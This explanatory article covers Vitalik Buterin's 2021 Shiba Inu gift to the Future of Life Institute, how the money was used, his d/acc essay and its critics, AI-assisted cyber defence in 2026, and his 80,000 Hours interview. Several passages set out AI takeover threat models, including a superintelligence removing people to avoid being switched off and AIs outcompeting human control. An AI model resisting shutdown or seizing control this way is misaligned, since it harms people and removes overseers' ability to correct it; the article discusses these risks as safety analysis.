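# Vitalik Buterin as AI safety donor and advocate of defensive acceleration (d/acc)

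## The 2021 Shiba Inu gift and how the money was used

Vitalik Buterin, born in 1994, is a Russian-Canadian programmer and a co-founder of Ethereum, a blockchain launched in 2015. A blockchain is a public ledger of transactions maintained by a network of computers rather than by a bank or company. Ethereum also runs small programs, so anyone can issue a new currency, or token, on it. Its main currency, ether, made Buterin a billionaire in his twenties. He is one of the largest individual donors to AI safety, and since November 2023 he has argued for defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that protect people without concentrating power.

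Most of Buterin's money for AI work went to one recipient, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), in 2021. FLI is a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Its founders in 2014 were the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and the researchers Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark. Their central concern is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. With AI, they fear that systems far more capable than people will pursue aims their makers did not intend, and that people will be unable to stop or correct them.

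FLI was a small organisation until 2021. It took in about $13.5 million from 2014 to 2020, with only $482,479 of that in 2020, according to the tax filings in *Future Of Life Institute*, a page in ProPublica's nonprofit database.

### The tokens and how Buterin disposed of them

Shiba Inu (SHIB) started in August 2020 as a joke token and a rival to Dogecoin, which was also a joke. Its creator, who used the alias Ryoshi, issued one quadrillion tokens and sent half of them to Buterin without being asked. *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India's COVID-19 crisis?* (McGregor, Lau and Mukherji, 2021), an article in Fortune, quotes Ryoshi's mock white paper: "There is no greatness without vulnerability." Ryoshi reasoned that the token would thrive as long as Buterin did not sell.

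Buterin himself wrote that the makers wanted to advertise that he owned half the supply. Malwa (2026) covered his post for CoinDesk on 13 March in *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI...*. The two accounts are broadly compatible, since a famous holder who never sells both attracts buyers and supports the price. The makers of two other dog-themed tokens, Akita Inu and Dogelon Mars, had tried the same thing, according to Stockhead's *Buterin recounts 'insanely crazy' Shiba Inu story*, which covered a podcast interview he gave soon after the sale.

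In spring 2021 the price of SHIB rose steeply, and Buterin wanted to get rid of his tokens before it collapsed. He called his stepmother in Canada and had her read out a 78-digit number from a paper in his closet, so he could add it to a second 78-digit number he had with him. An Ethereum private key written in decimal has up to 78 digits, so the sum was presumably the key to the wallet. He sold what he could for ether and gave $50 million to GiveWell, which directs donations mainly to global health charities.

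On 12 May 2021 Buterin announced that he had sent over 50 trillion SHIB, along with other meme tokens and 500 ether, to the India Covid Crypto Relief Fund, or CryptoRelief. The entrepreneur Sandeep Nailwal had set up the fund less than three weeks earlier, during India's second wave of COVID-19. A second large block of SHIB went to FLI. According to Malwa, Buterin sold some of his SHIB and split the remainder equally between CryptoRelief and FLI. That cannot be true of his whole holding, because 50 trillion is only a tenth of the 500 trillion SHIB he held. Later that month he destroyed most of the rest by sending it to an address from which nobody can spend.

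Buterin says he chose FLI because its roadmap covered all the major existential risks and included work on peace and on "epistemics", or how a society finds out what is true.

### Paper value and cash

The paper value of a holding is the latest market price multiplied by the number of tokens. The latest price is only what the most recent buyer paid, often for a small quantity. A large seller uses up the best offers and then has to accept lower ones.

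Many Ethereum tokens trade on automated exchanges, where a formula determines how far a sale lowers the price. A typical exchange holds a pool of *x* tokens and *y* dollars' worth of ether, and sets prices so that the product of the two stays constant. Someone who sells *s* tokens into the pool receives *y* × *s* / (*x* + *s*). Suppose a pool holds 10 trillion tokens and $100 million of ether. The price is then $0.00001, and 50 trillion tokens have a paper value of $500 million. Selling them all at once would bring in $83 million, about 17 percent of that, and would push the price down by 97 percent. Even a larger sale could not bring in more than the $100 million in the pool. Selling gradually brings in more, because new buyers arrive between sales.

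SHIB's price fell 33 percent within a day of Buterin's announcement, before CryptoRelief had sold its tokens. The fall took nearly $4 billion off the token's total market value. Kris Marszalek, chief executive of the exchange Crypto.com, told McGregor and colleagues that the gift's cash value was probably much lower than its quoted value, and he advised the fund to sell slowly. At their peak, Buterin's meme tokens were together worth about $13 billion on paper, according to the forum essay *How Effective Altruists Influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate $1 Billion in Crypto*.

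FLI's share of the cryptocurrency is usually valued at $665.8 million, the figure given by InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups. Buterin expected FLI to get $10 million to $25 million for it. By his account, FLI raised roughly $500 million, about 75 percent of that value and 20 to 50 times what he had expected.

FLI's tax filings broadly support Buterin's figure. For 2021 the institute reported $670.5 million in contributions and a loss of $123.6 million on the sale of assets. A charity records a gift at its market value on arrival, and if it later sells the gift for less, it records the difference as a loss. The $665.8 million that many accounts give as the size of the gift is the tokens' market value on arrival, and FLI never had that much to spend. If the whole 2021 loss came from the tokens, they brought in about $542 million, or 81 percent of that value. FLI reported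 a further loss of $90.0 million on asset sales in 2022. If all of that also came from tokens it still held at the end of 2021, the total drops to about $452 million. Buterin's round number is near the middle of that range.

CryptoRelief managed a similar sale, Buterin says. By mid-October 2021 it had collected $429.6 million from all its donors and paid out $36.3 million.

### Where FLI put the money

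FLI's first public use of the gift was a $25 million multi-year grants programme, which *FLI June 2021 Newsletter* (Gilgallon, 2021) credited to Buterin and "the Shiba Inu community". The sum equals the top of the range Buterin had expected and is about a twentieth of what FLI raised.

The Future of Life Institute planned to fund projects through Shiba Inu Grants and people through Vitalik Buterin Fellowships. The awards were meant to support direct work on existential risk, such as AI alignment, as well as efforts to improve cooperation between countries and develop shared positive visions of the future. The fellowships later narrowed to research on AI existential safety. Doctoral fellows at universities in the US, UK and Canada receive $40,000 a year and postdoctoral fellows $80,000, each with a further $10,000 for research costs.

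Far larger sums moved in 2022, when the net assets of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) fell from $537.1 million to $11.6 million. In its accounts for 2022 and 2023, FLI attributed $150.8 million of the fall to investment losses and $372.7 million to grants. At least half of the grant money went to FLI's own sister organisations, so no more than half can have gone to outside researchers as ordinary grants.

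The biggest grant, $162.6 million, established the Lightcone Foundation, a new body whose four directors all sat on FLI's five-member board. Another $25.0 million set up the Future of Life Foundation, which Lightcone exists to support. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a grants database, lists both grants but wrongly dates them to 2025. Lightcone reported receiving exactly $162.6 million in its 2022 tax filing, which Siviq reproduces, and the filing already names the Future of Life Foundation. The two grants total $187.6 million. Kindora lists no recipients that would come close to accounting for the other $185 million or so of that year's grants.

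Lightcone in turn put $10 million into a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2022. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity, which owns the money while the donor recommends who should receive it. Outsiders usually cannot tell which account paid for which grant. FLI also gave the same foundation a separate $10 million to support FLI's mission. Kindora dates this gift to 2024, but FLI's grants that year totaled less than $10 million, so it must be older.

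Five years after the gift, it still funds FLI almost entirely, through Lightcone, which now works as FLI's endowment. Lightcone gave FLI an unrestricted donation of about €20.2 million in 2024, according to the German parliament's lobbying register (Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026)). FLI's other donors contributed about $85,000 that year, according to an earlier version of the institute's finance page. In 2025 Lightcone gave $45.2 million, which was more than 99 percent of FLI's income.

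### Research, policy and public campaigns

FLI's public profile has changed considerably since 2021. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking AI developers to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at almost every intellectual task. It published a "Pro-Human AI Declaration" in March 2026. The spending figures below come from the Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* for 2023 and 2024 and its *Financial Statements* for 2025.

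| Millions of dollars | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to charitable organisations | 9.2 | 7.3 | 26.7 |
| Marketing and communications | 1.0 | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| Payroll | 2.6 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Total spending | 16.3 | 17.4 | 46.2 |

Spending on marketing and communications grew sixfold in two years, and its share of the total rose from 6 to 13 percent. Grants remained the largest item, at 58 percent in 2025. Some of the grants also pay for advocacy, so these categories don't fully separate research from advocacy.

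According to Siviq's copy of its 2024 tax filing, FLI paid $1.5 million to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, $750,000 to the Federation of American Scientists for work on AI and global risk, and $365,000 for collaboration with a Berkeley centre that studies AI alignment. Another $2.5 million, given through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, funded a mix of groups and projects, including the youth-led AI policy organisation Encode and academic research on nuclear war. FLI's contractors included the security firm Mithril, which received $1.5 million for research on securing computing hardware, and the communications firm Bryson Gillette, which received $1.1 million.

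Lobbying fees came to $277,827, under 2 percent of the year's spending. US tax law defines lobbying narrowly, mostly as attempts to influence particular legislation, so this figure leaves out much of what most people would call political work.

In March 2026 Buterin publicly objected to what he described as FLI's turn towards cultural and political action. FLI's accounts show a shift in that direction, but they do not support Malwa's claim that FLI "is now deploying hundreds of millions of dollars" in this way, because the institute spent $80 million in total from 2023 to 2025. Most of the traceable money from 2022 went into reserve.

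### What say the donor kept

The documents don't show Buterin having any say in how the Future of Life Institute (FLI) uses his gift. FLI calls the gift "unconditional" and states in *Finances* that Buterin, its "largest donor by far", has no formal or informal role in its decisions. Consistent with this, the auditors' report for 2025 lists no donor restrictions on any of FLI's assets. Tallinn has also given money to FLI, but he votes as one of its five directors.

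Buterin's conduct also suggests that he had no formal control over FLI. He told FLI about his concerns several times before he published them, and a donor with a board seat or a veto would have had less need to post publicly. He could not take the money back, and FLI did not urgently need a second gift.

### His other giving

CryptoRelief spent part of its half on medical infrastructure in India. It used another part to support Balvi, an initiative Buterin directs that funds research on defence against pandemics. Because he directs it, Balvi is a better guide to his priorities than the spending he did not direct. Its focus, protection against disease, is also central to d/acc.

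He has also made smaller gifts. In April 2022 he sent 1,500 ether, then worth about $5 million, to two funds for Ukraine and let the recipients announce the gift, Fortune (2022) reported. He gave $763,970 in ether to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations concerned with existential risk from AI, according to the encyclopedia article *Vitalik Buterin*. That donation was less than 0.2% of what FLI raised from its tokens.

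His most recent large commitment is to engineering. In March 2026 he said he had allocated about $40 million to secure hardware and systems, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety*. That is less than a tenth of what FLI received, but Buterin chose both the amount and the purpose. In 2021 he did not foresee how much FLI would receive or much of what it would do with the money.

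## "My techno-optimism" and the case for defensive acceleration

Buterin coined the term "d/acc" in November 2023, when the technology industry was arguing over how fast AI should advance. In October, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had published a "techno-optimist manifesto", which called for more technology and freer markets and attacked what he saw as an ideology of stagnation. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), the view that technology, including AI, should advance as fast as possible, was gaining followers online. On 17 November, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days after employees threatened to quit en masse.

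Ten days after the dismissal, Buterin (2023) set out his own position in *My techno-optimism*. He wrote that people hostile to technology see safety behind them and dystopia ahead, while accelerationists see danger behind and utopia ahead. Buterin sees danger behind and several roads ahead, some good and some bad.

### The cost of delay and the choice of direction

Buterin begins by arguing for rapid technological progress. His main evidence is a chart of life expectancy in several countries since 1900. The chart shows dips during both world wars, the 1918 influenza pandemic and China's Great Leap Forward, but the long-term rise is far larger than any of them. He concludes that even a decade of delay does great harm, and he criticises the slow approval of COVID-19 tests and malaria vaccines. The chart is good evidence for the combined effect of a century of changes in food, sanitation, medicine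 and infrastructure, but it can't separate the technologies that helped from those that did harm. Buterin next argues that people have to choose between them.

Climate change is Buterin's main example of progress going wrong. He accepts that new technology often repairs damage done by older technology, but he denies that this happens by itself. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it in the Montreal Protocol. Solar power became cheap after decades of public concern led governments and companies to fund research. He argues that the pursuit of profit alone would not have led technology in these directions.

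Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about how science and technology develop, replied two days later in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023). He liked the essay but asked how the market would have to change. Safety and security are often public goods. People benefit from them whether or not they pay, so companies supply too little of them. Nielsen noted that the makers of COVID-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and he thought the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. Buterin's essay doesn't specify a remedy. He has funded such goods himself, for example through Balvi, but this approach is limited by how much money the donor has.

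### Three reasons to treat AI as an exception

Buterin regards AI as a new kind of mind that may overtake the human one, so he thinks its rise is closer to humans surpassing monkeys than to the invention of the printing press or the aeroplane. He gives three reasons for special caution.

One risk is extinction. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with protection against being switched off, a pattern that researchers call instrumental convergence. People use resources and might try to switch a machine off, so a superintelligent AI could have reason to remove them whatever its final goal was. Nobody knows how to make an AI care about people reliably in unfamiliar situations. Buterin cites a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers, on average, put the chance that AI kills everyone at 5 to 10 percent, about a person's chance of dying from an injury or another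 non-biological cause. The survey's questions also covered outcomes comparable to extinction, such as permanent disempowerment, so the figures aren't for extinction alone. Buterin calls the argument speculative but takes it seriously because it has survived more than a decade of scrutiny.

Another reason is that a harmless superintelligence could still leave people with nothing to decide. Buterin asked people to name a fictional future with superintelligent AI that they would want to live in, and the most common answer was Iain Banks's Culture novels. Humans in those books live comfortably for centuries while AIs called Minds make the important decisions, which in Buterin's view makes the humans pets. He also doesn't expect humans to stay in command, because societies that let machines decide would outcompete societies that insist on human control. Nielsen objected that chess computers play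 far better than people and show no sign of taking over the world championship. But the organisers can exclude computers, and nobody has the same power over rival companies or armies.

The remaining reason is that AI could strengthen dictatorships. Rulers have always needed many people to watch the population and to fight for them, and those people could look away or refuse. Buterin describes governments that let a protest go ahead, identify the participants with surveillance technology, and quietly go after them later. OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and he fears that AI would similarly let an elite of 500, or a board of five, control a country, with robot soldiers that would not refuse orders. Such a regime might last forever, because its opponents would have no distant region left in which to regroup.

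Because of this fear, Buterin also distrusts the proposal, favoured by many AI safety advocates, to put a single international body in charge of the most advanced AI. OpenAI's board, a small version of the same idea, was supposed to restrain the company, but it acted on secret information and would not explain itself, and the staff sided with the chief executive. Buterin also ran nine polls on social media, asking whether people would rather let one body monopolise advanced AI with a ten-year head start or have everyone wait ten years. The proposed monopolist was a company, a government or a multinational body. Most respondents chose delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them. The polls are weak evidence of wider public opinion because, as Nielsen pointed out, Buterin's followers tend to be people who want alternatives to state-run money.

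### What d/acc means

Buterin offers d/acc as a way to reduce such risks without giving anyone that much power. The "d" stands for defence, decentralisation, democracy and differential. Defence refers to the offence-defence balance, or whether a given technology makes it easier and cheaper to attack or to protect. Decentralisation means preferring protections that people can run without a large central authority, and democracy means better tools for making decisions together. "Differential" comes from differential technology development, an older idea that society should speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Unlike supporters of e/acc, who would accelerate everything, Buterin wants to choose which technologies to accelerate.

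He also claims that places that are easy to defend tend to develop freer government. Mountainous Switzerland gives much of its power to cantons and referendums, and the highland peoples of Zomia, in Southeast Asia, long stayed outside the reach of states. The open Eurasian steppe was harder to defend and less free. These cases give the claim some support, but they are selective. Afghanistan's mountains have also frustrated invaders without producing free government, and the flat Netherlands has been free for a long time.

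Buterin's argument that better protection reduces the need for punishment doesn't depend on geography. With faster vaccines, for instance, there is less reason to go after people who spread a disease. A community that cannot protect itself from a harm has to find and penalise whoever causes it, and communities are bad at this. Buterin saw an example at Gitcoin, which funds Ethereum projects by matching small donations. He proposed letting donors also pay a dollar to reduce a project's funding, and many people hated the idea. He infers that groups find it much harder to agree on penalties than on rewards, and so tend to leave penalties to a central board.

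### The four domains

Buterin divides defensive technology into four domains. Two are physical and differ in scale, with one covering large objects and infrastructure and the other covering biology. The two digital domains are cyber defence, where reasonable people can easily agree on who the attacker is, and information defence, where they often can't.

For large-scale physical defence, Buterin prioritises resilient infrastructure over missile shields, because most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains. One of his examples is Starlink, the satellite internet service that helped keep Ukraine connected after Russia's invasion. Its dishes connect through satellites to ground stations that may be in another country, so destroying local cables and phone masts doesn't cut the connection. But Starlink is not decentralised, even though it is defensive, because SpaceX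 controls the network.

In biology, cleaner indoor air is one passive defence. Infected people breathe out particles that hang in the air, and ventilation or filters remove many of them before anyone else inhales them. If each case infects three others, one case leads to about 59,000 new infections in the tenth round of transmission. If clean air halves the number each case infects, the tenth round has about 58. Buterin wants to combine this with early detection and with vaccines that people can give themselves by nose spray, all within a month of an outbreak. Balvi has funded vaccine projects and EPIWATCH, which searches public data for signs of epidemics, and it insists that the work be open source.

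His main cyber example is the zero-knowledge proof, which can prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. A passport chip holds data that the issuing government has signed with a secret key. Software can turn that signature into a proof that the owner is a citizen of a given country, and a website can check the proof without learning the owner's name. The software can also derive a fixed code from the passport to prevent anyone from registering twice. Thousands of people had already used a related application, Zupass, for conference tickets.

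For information defence, Buterin praises Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter) that adds context to misleading posts. Volunteers write notes and rate each other's. A simple majority would let the larger political camp win, so the algorithm looks for agreement across camps. In simplified form, it models each rating as

*r* = *m* + *u* + *n* + *v* × *s*

where *m* is the average rating, *u* is the rater's general generosity, *n* is the note's helpfulness, *v* is the rater's viewpoint and *s* is the note's slant. When only one camp likes a note, the product *v* × *s* accounts for the high ratings and *n* stays low. When opposing camps both like it, the product can't account for that, and *n* rises. X displays the note if *n* is high enough.

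Buterin admits that "defence" only loosely describes some tools in this domain, because they mainly help well-meaning people find agreement. He also concedes that work in the four domains doesn't solve the problem of superintelligence. He doubts that many competing AIs would stay in balance and hopes instead that humans will merge with AI.

### Reception

The essay pleased people who rarely agreed with each other. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, said it might be the only thing that both Andreessen and AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes, an account that warns of AI catastrophe, had shared approvingly. Buterin thought it helped that he took seriously both the fear that AI will kill everyone and the fear that it will produce a totalitarian world government. Roberts (2023), in *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now*, praised Buterin's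 lack of contempt for opponents. The crypto news outlet Unchained was less enthusiastic and saw d/acc as a rebranding of the left-wing libertarianism common among Ethereum's supporters. That description fits d/acc's emphasis on decentralisation better than its work on vaccines and clean air.

The essay also had practical effects. According to 80,000 Hours, the startup incubator Entrepreneur First launched a programme for companies building defensive technology. It covered founders' living expenses for 12 weeks in exchange for an option to invest $250,000. This partly answers Nielsen's question about who pays, but only for defences that customers will buy.

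Nielsen argued that technology gives control to the people who make the tools, and that open source changes this less than its supporters think, because very few people can modify the software they use. His largest concern was about what he calls "recipes for ruin": technologies that anyone could make cheaply and that could destroy civilisation. He finds d/acc very sensible if no such technologies exist. If some do, ignorance of them may be the only protection, and d/acc includes no plan for keeping people ignorant. Buterin's examples of repair don't address this concern, because in each of them society survived the damage long enough to fix it.

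Nielsen also doubted that anyone can sort technologies into defensive and offensive. Countries with nuclear weapons often describe them as defensive, and a government can kill people by withholding a vaccine, which nobody would call a weapon. Buterin had anticipated the objection. He compared "defence" to "freedom", a word that is useful even though people dispute borderline cases, and noted that nuclear weapons favour attack while nuclear power favours neither side. This reply doesn't fully address Nielsen's claim, which is that most technologies are dual-use, not just the borderline ones. In such cases the balance depends on who gets the technology first and how quickly others can respond.

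### Cyber defence in 2026

AI that finds software flaws is dual-use, since the same discovery can help a programmer fix a system or a thief break into it. In 2023 Buterin was fairly hopeful about computer security. He pointed out that hackers had had over a decade to steal hundreds of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, and that most of it had not been stolen.

EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future* reported that he remained hopeful in May 2026, writing on X that "AI-assisted formal verification is a major part of the reason why". In September he again rejected the idea that AI hacking dooms cybersecurity and cryptocurrency, according to Singh's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto* (2026).

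Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what it should. Ordinary tests try a limited number of inputs, while a proof covers all of them. The programmer writes a specification, such as "no user can withdraw more than their balance". An AI then writes a proof that the code always satisfies it. Nobody has to trust the AI, because a proof checker rejects the proof if any step is wrong. In the essay that ChainCatcher reposted, Buterin describes developers who do this with a checker called Lean. An attacker normally needs only one flaw while the defender has to find them all, and a proof removes that advantage for everything the specification covers.

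Formal verification used to be too laborious for most software. AI can now make it much faster and cheaper, according to Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, though Galois, a company that works on formal verification, has an interest in the claim. The weak point is the specification. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, warns that Lean proofs depend heavily on how the theorem is stated, which human experts often have to check. As EtherWorld describes Buterin's model, only a small core of a system would be verified, and less important code would run in sandboxes that limit the damage it can do.

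Most existing software has no such core, and its maintainers still repair flaws one at a time. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to help them. It gave selected partners access to its Mythos model to find flaws in critical software, and it reported flaws in open-source projects itself. By early November, its public ledger listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Since September, the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used file-transfer tool, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Poireault (2026) brought the analysis to a wider audience in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

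The fix rate of 0.6 percent (217 of 37,966) is too harsh a measure, because most of the findings are candidates that no person has checked. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that by October its staff had reviewed about 6,000 of 29,000, and it names human validation as the bottleneck. Against those 6,000, the rate is nearer 4 percent. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. Even so, AI is finding flaws in open-source software much faster than people are fixing them. This doesn't refute Buterin's case for proofs, but it means the years before proofs become common could favour attackers. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic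 and other signatories of an August letter spoke of a "defenders' window" and urged quick use of it.

A proof that a program implements an encryption method correctly doesn't help if the method itself is weak, and cryptographers trust most methods because many attempts to break them have failed. In July, Mythos helped researchers weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and find a new attack on a reduced version of the common cipher AES. Neither result affected systems in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). By October, Buterin was warning that AI could weaken the cryptography behind digital assets and private messages, according to *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns* (Ishtiaque, 2026).

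On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the US post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, were unaffected. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027. The statement doesn't name the affected algorithms, so it is unclear whether Ethereum is exposed. But blockchains and zero-knowledge proofs, the cyber defences that Buterin emphasised most in 2023, rely on cryptography for their security.

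Defenders got a head start here, and replacements already exist, which supports the idea that AI can favour defence. Defenders had that head start because two companies tested unreleased models and told the US government before telling the public. Glasswing likewise depended on Anthropic deciding who could use Mythos. Buterin had hoped for defences that don't rely on large central actors, but in these two cases, wider access to the models would have given attackers the same tools.

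## The 80,000 Hours interview and his first proposals for regulating AI, 2024 to early 2025

Rob Wiblin recorded a long interview with Buterin about "My techno-optimism" in early March 2024, and 80,000 Hours released it in late July. Wiblin and Buterin agreed about most of the dangers, but Wiblin pressed him on how his plan would work if superintelligence came soon. Buterin had only a partial answer, and he published a fuller one in January 2025.

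### A slightly lower p(doom)

In 2023 Buterin put his p(doom), his estimate of the probability that AI leads to extinction or a comparably terrible outcome, at around 10 percent. He told Wiblin it had fallen to 8 or 9 percent. He thought a catastrophe within five years had become less likely because AI seemed to have improved less between March 2023 and March 2024 than in the year before.

Buterin had two possible explanations for the slowdown. Developers had learned that spending far more on training was worthwhile, and perhaps they could make that jump only once. Engineers might also have become more cautious as AI risk became widely known, though he wasn't convinced of this. Wiblin doubted the first explanation, because GPT-4 had cost roughly $100 million to train and the largest technology companies could afford far more.

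The slowdown did not last. Ten months later, *d/acc: one year later* (Buterin, 2025) noted that newer models such as OpenAI's o1 were shifting costs from training to inference, the computing a model does while it answers. Developers had found another way to get better results by spending more. Progress in 2025 and 2026 was much faster than in the year Buterin had in mind, so his reason for lowering the estimate, which he had done by only a point or two, no longer holds.

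Wiblin called 10 percent almost the most inconvenient probability to have, because the benefits of AI would easily justify going ahead at one in 1,000, while going ahead at one in two would be crazy. Buterin compared the situation to COVID-19. He thought people would have united against a disease that killed 45 percent of its victims and ignored one no worse than flu, but they fought over COVID-19 because its severity was in between.

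### Distrust of authority

Wiblin suspected that much of the dispute over whether AI will turn against its makers is really about trust in authority. People who most fear an all-powerful government will resist any argument that seems to call for one, while those who trust governments more may be willing to tolerate central control.

Buterin agreed and said such distrust extends beyond American libertarians. Many countries, he said, restrict American technology partly because they fear American spying. He said people might accept their own government controlling the most powerful AI, but they should imagine a major government picked at random controlling it. Wiblin attributed his own relative trust to growing up in Australia, which is well run, and Buterin replied that he came from Russia.

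This diagnosis rests on two people's impressions and doesn't settle which danger is greater. But it suggests that safety measures would win wider support if they needed little new central authority. Buterin looked for such measures in his later proposals.

### One AI or many

Buterin described the case for a single, centrally controlled AI. Its operators could switch it off in an emergency, and rival countries and companies would not be racing each other and cutting corners. A milder version is the "pivotal act", an idea from the online forum LessWrong. A superintelligent AI would do one thing that makes the world easier to defend, such as destroying every large chip facility, and then shut down.

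The alternative, which he called "polytheistic AI", gives every country, and perhaps every company and person, its own AI. This arrangement is preferable in ordinary political theory because no one is strong enough to dominate the rest. Buterin was unsure whether the balance would last, and thought it depended on how growth works.

As an illustration, suppose two AIs start with capabilities of 1.0 and 1.1. With exponential growth, each improves at a rate proportional to its capability, and the second stays 1.1 times as capable as the first. Now suppose that better AIs are also better at improving themselves, so that growth is proportional to the square of capability, *c*. With a rate constant of 1, capability at time *t* is

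*c*(*t*) = *c*₀ / (1 − *c*₀*t*)

where *c*₀ is the starting value.

| | Start | Time 0.8 | Time 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential: first AI | 1.0 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Exponential: second AI | 1.1 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Ratio | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Squared: first AI | 1.0 | 5.0 | 10 |
| Squared: second AI | 1.1 | 9.2 | 110 |
| Ratio | 1.1 | 1.8 | 11 |

The formula makes the second AI's capability infinite at about time 0.91, so it can describe growth only until chips, energy or ideas run short. It also treats the two AIs as isolated, but real developers hire each other's staff and copy each other's methods, which narrows gaps. Buterin's worry applies only if the leader improves faster than the others can copy it. He thought the worst case would be a sudden leap, such as an algorithm that gave its discoverer a huge advantage overnight.

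Many AIs could be dangerous even if none of them pulled ahead. Wiblin raised an objection from Wei Dai, a computer scientist and cryptographer, who expected AI to speed up every branch of technology at once. If just one branch strongly favoured attackers, that might destroy civilisation. Buterin replied that strong defences in one area can make up for weak ones in another. Cannons defeated castles, but warfare as a whole did not clearly become easier for the attacker. He worried more about the transition, because sudden jumps in technology tempt people to use force. His reply works for wars, in which the losing side usually survives, but not for a weapon that could kill everyone.

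Wiblin also distinguished attacks on machines from attacks on people, because programmers can change flawed code almost at will but nobody can rewrite human biology to remove a weakness. Buterin proposed putting protective machines between people and the world. Some cryptocurrency wallets already simulate a payment and warn the user if it looks like a scam, and AI assistants could do the same for everything a person reads online. For disease, both men thought clean indoor air might work against many threats.

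### Merging with AI

Buterin hoped that humans would eventually become superintelligent themselves. Developers would start with tools that people steer closely, then add eye tracking and simple brain scanning, and later full brain-computer interfaces. In the end, people might upload their minds. He wanted accelerationists to focus on this work, and he thought a large brain-computer interface industry would have a commercial reason to argue against AI that is separate from humans.

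Wiblin thought this was a false hope, because dangerous AI could arrive within five or ten years and the interfaces would probably take longer. He also compared merging to building a flying machine around a live bird, which could only slow the machine down. A human brain might likewise hold back an AI that thinks much faster, and the competition that pushed people to adopt AI would then push them to drop the human part. Merging would work only if someone could ban AI without a human in it.

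Buterin replied that intelligence, unlike flight, isn't easy to specify, and that success among people depends heavily on politics, deception and reading others' intentions, which humans evolved to be good at. He added that developers already build their planes around birds, because they train AI on huge amounts of human text and video. This shows that human knowledge is useful for making AI, but not that the finished AI needs to be combined with a human. Buterin conceded that competition might eventually remove the human contribution, and even consciousness. He cited *The Age of Em*, a book by economist Robin Hanson about an economy of uploaded minds that copy themselves until none can afford leisure.

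They also disagreed about how bad it would be for humans to lose control. Wiblin had enjoyed his childhood, when adults he didn't understand kept him safe, and he could imagine enjoying something similar again. Buterin pointed to people who have made tens of millions of dollars and keep working. Wiblin answered that such people get more attention than those who prefer a quiet life.

### If superintelligence is five years away

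Critics had told Buterin that better vaccines and safer software would matter a great deal if superintelligence were 50 years away, but would come too late if it were five years away. He told Wiblin that he gave some probability to five years, some to 50 and some to 500, so it made sense to prepare for each. He also argued that people who want to delay AI need to know what they would use the extra time for, and d/acc gave them an answer. These arguments justify working on defences, but they leave open how anyone would delay AI.

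Entrepreneur First's programme for defensive startups, which the essay inspired, shows why timing matters. Matt Clifford, who co-founded the incubator and co-led the first international AI Safety Summit in 2023, called defensive acceleration "one of the most important ideas in the world today". After their first 12 weeks, founders got another 12 weeks of help preparing for their first large investment round. A company that starts raising money after about six months still has to develop its product, sell it and persuade people to install it.

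Buterin also worried that companies would adopt the d/acc label without changing what they do. He said that when he praised a goal within Ethereum, people changed their behaviour by about 10 percent and otherwise described their existing work as part of his vision.

By January 2025, Buterin considered the most compelling criticism of his essay to be the argument from short timelines. Its proponents expected AI to match humans in about three years and reach superintelligence three years later. They concluded that society must also slow down dangerous work, through regulation that powerful people may dislike. Buterin admitted he had offered no specific way to do this, and he set out what he would support if AI risk were high and superintelligence perhaps five years away.

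### Rules with narrow limits

Buterin's suggestions in the interview were modest. He wanted regulators to exempt any model that runs on realistic consumer hardware. The main benefits of open-source AI are that users can keep their data private, adapt the model and rely on it not to change or disappear. Users get those benefits only from models small enough for them to run, so he thought governments could regulate the largest models without losing much. UK officials had responded well to the idea of rules based on scale. But the exemption would cover more powerful models as laptops improve, and Buterin said that a laptop would eventually be able to run a superintelligence.

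He also saw merit in the UK's approach of learning to evaluate models before regulating them. A government that acts too early wastes public trust, but if it builds expertise first, it can act well when it needs to. The danger is that no clear warning will come in time, and Buterin acknowledged that nobody knows whether one will.

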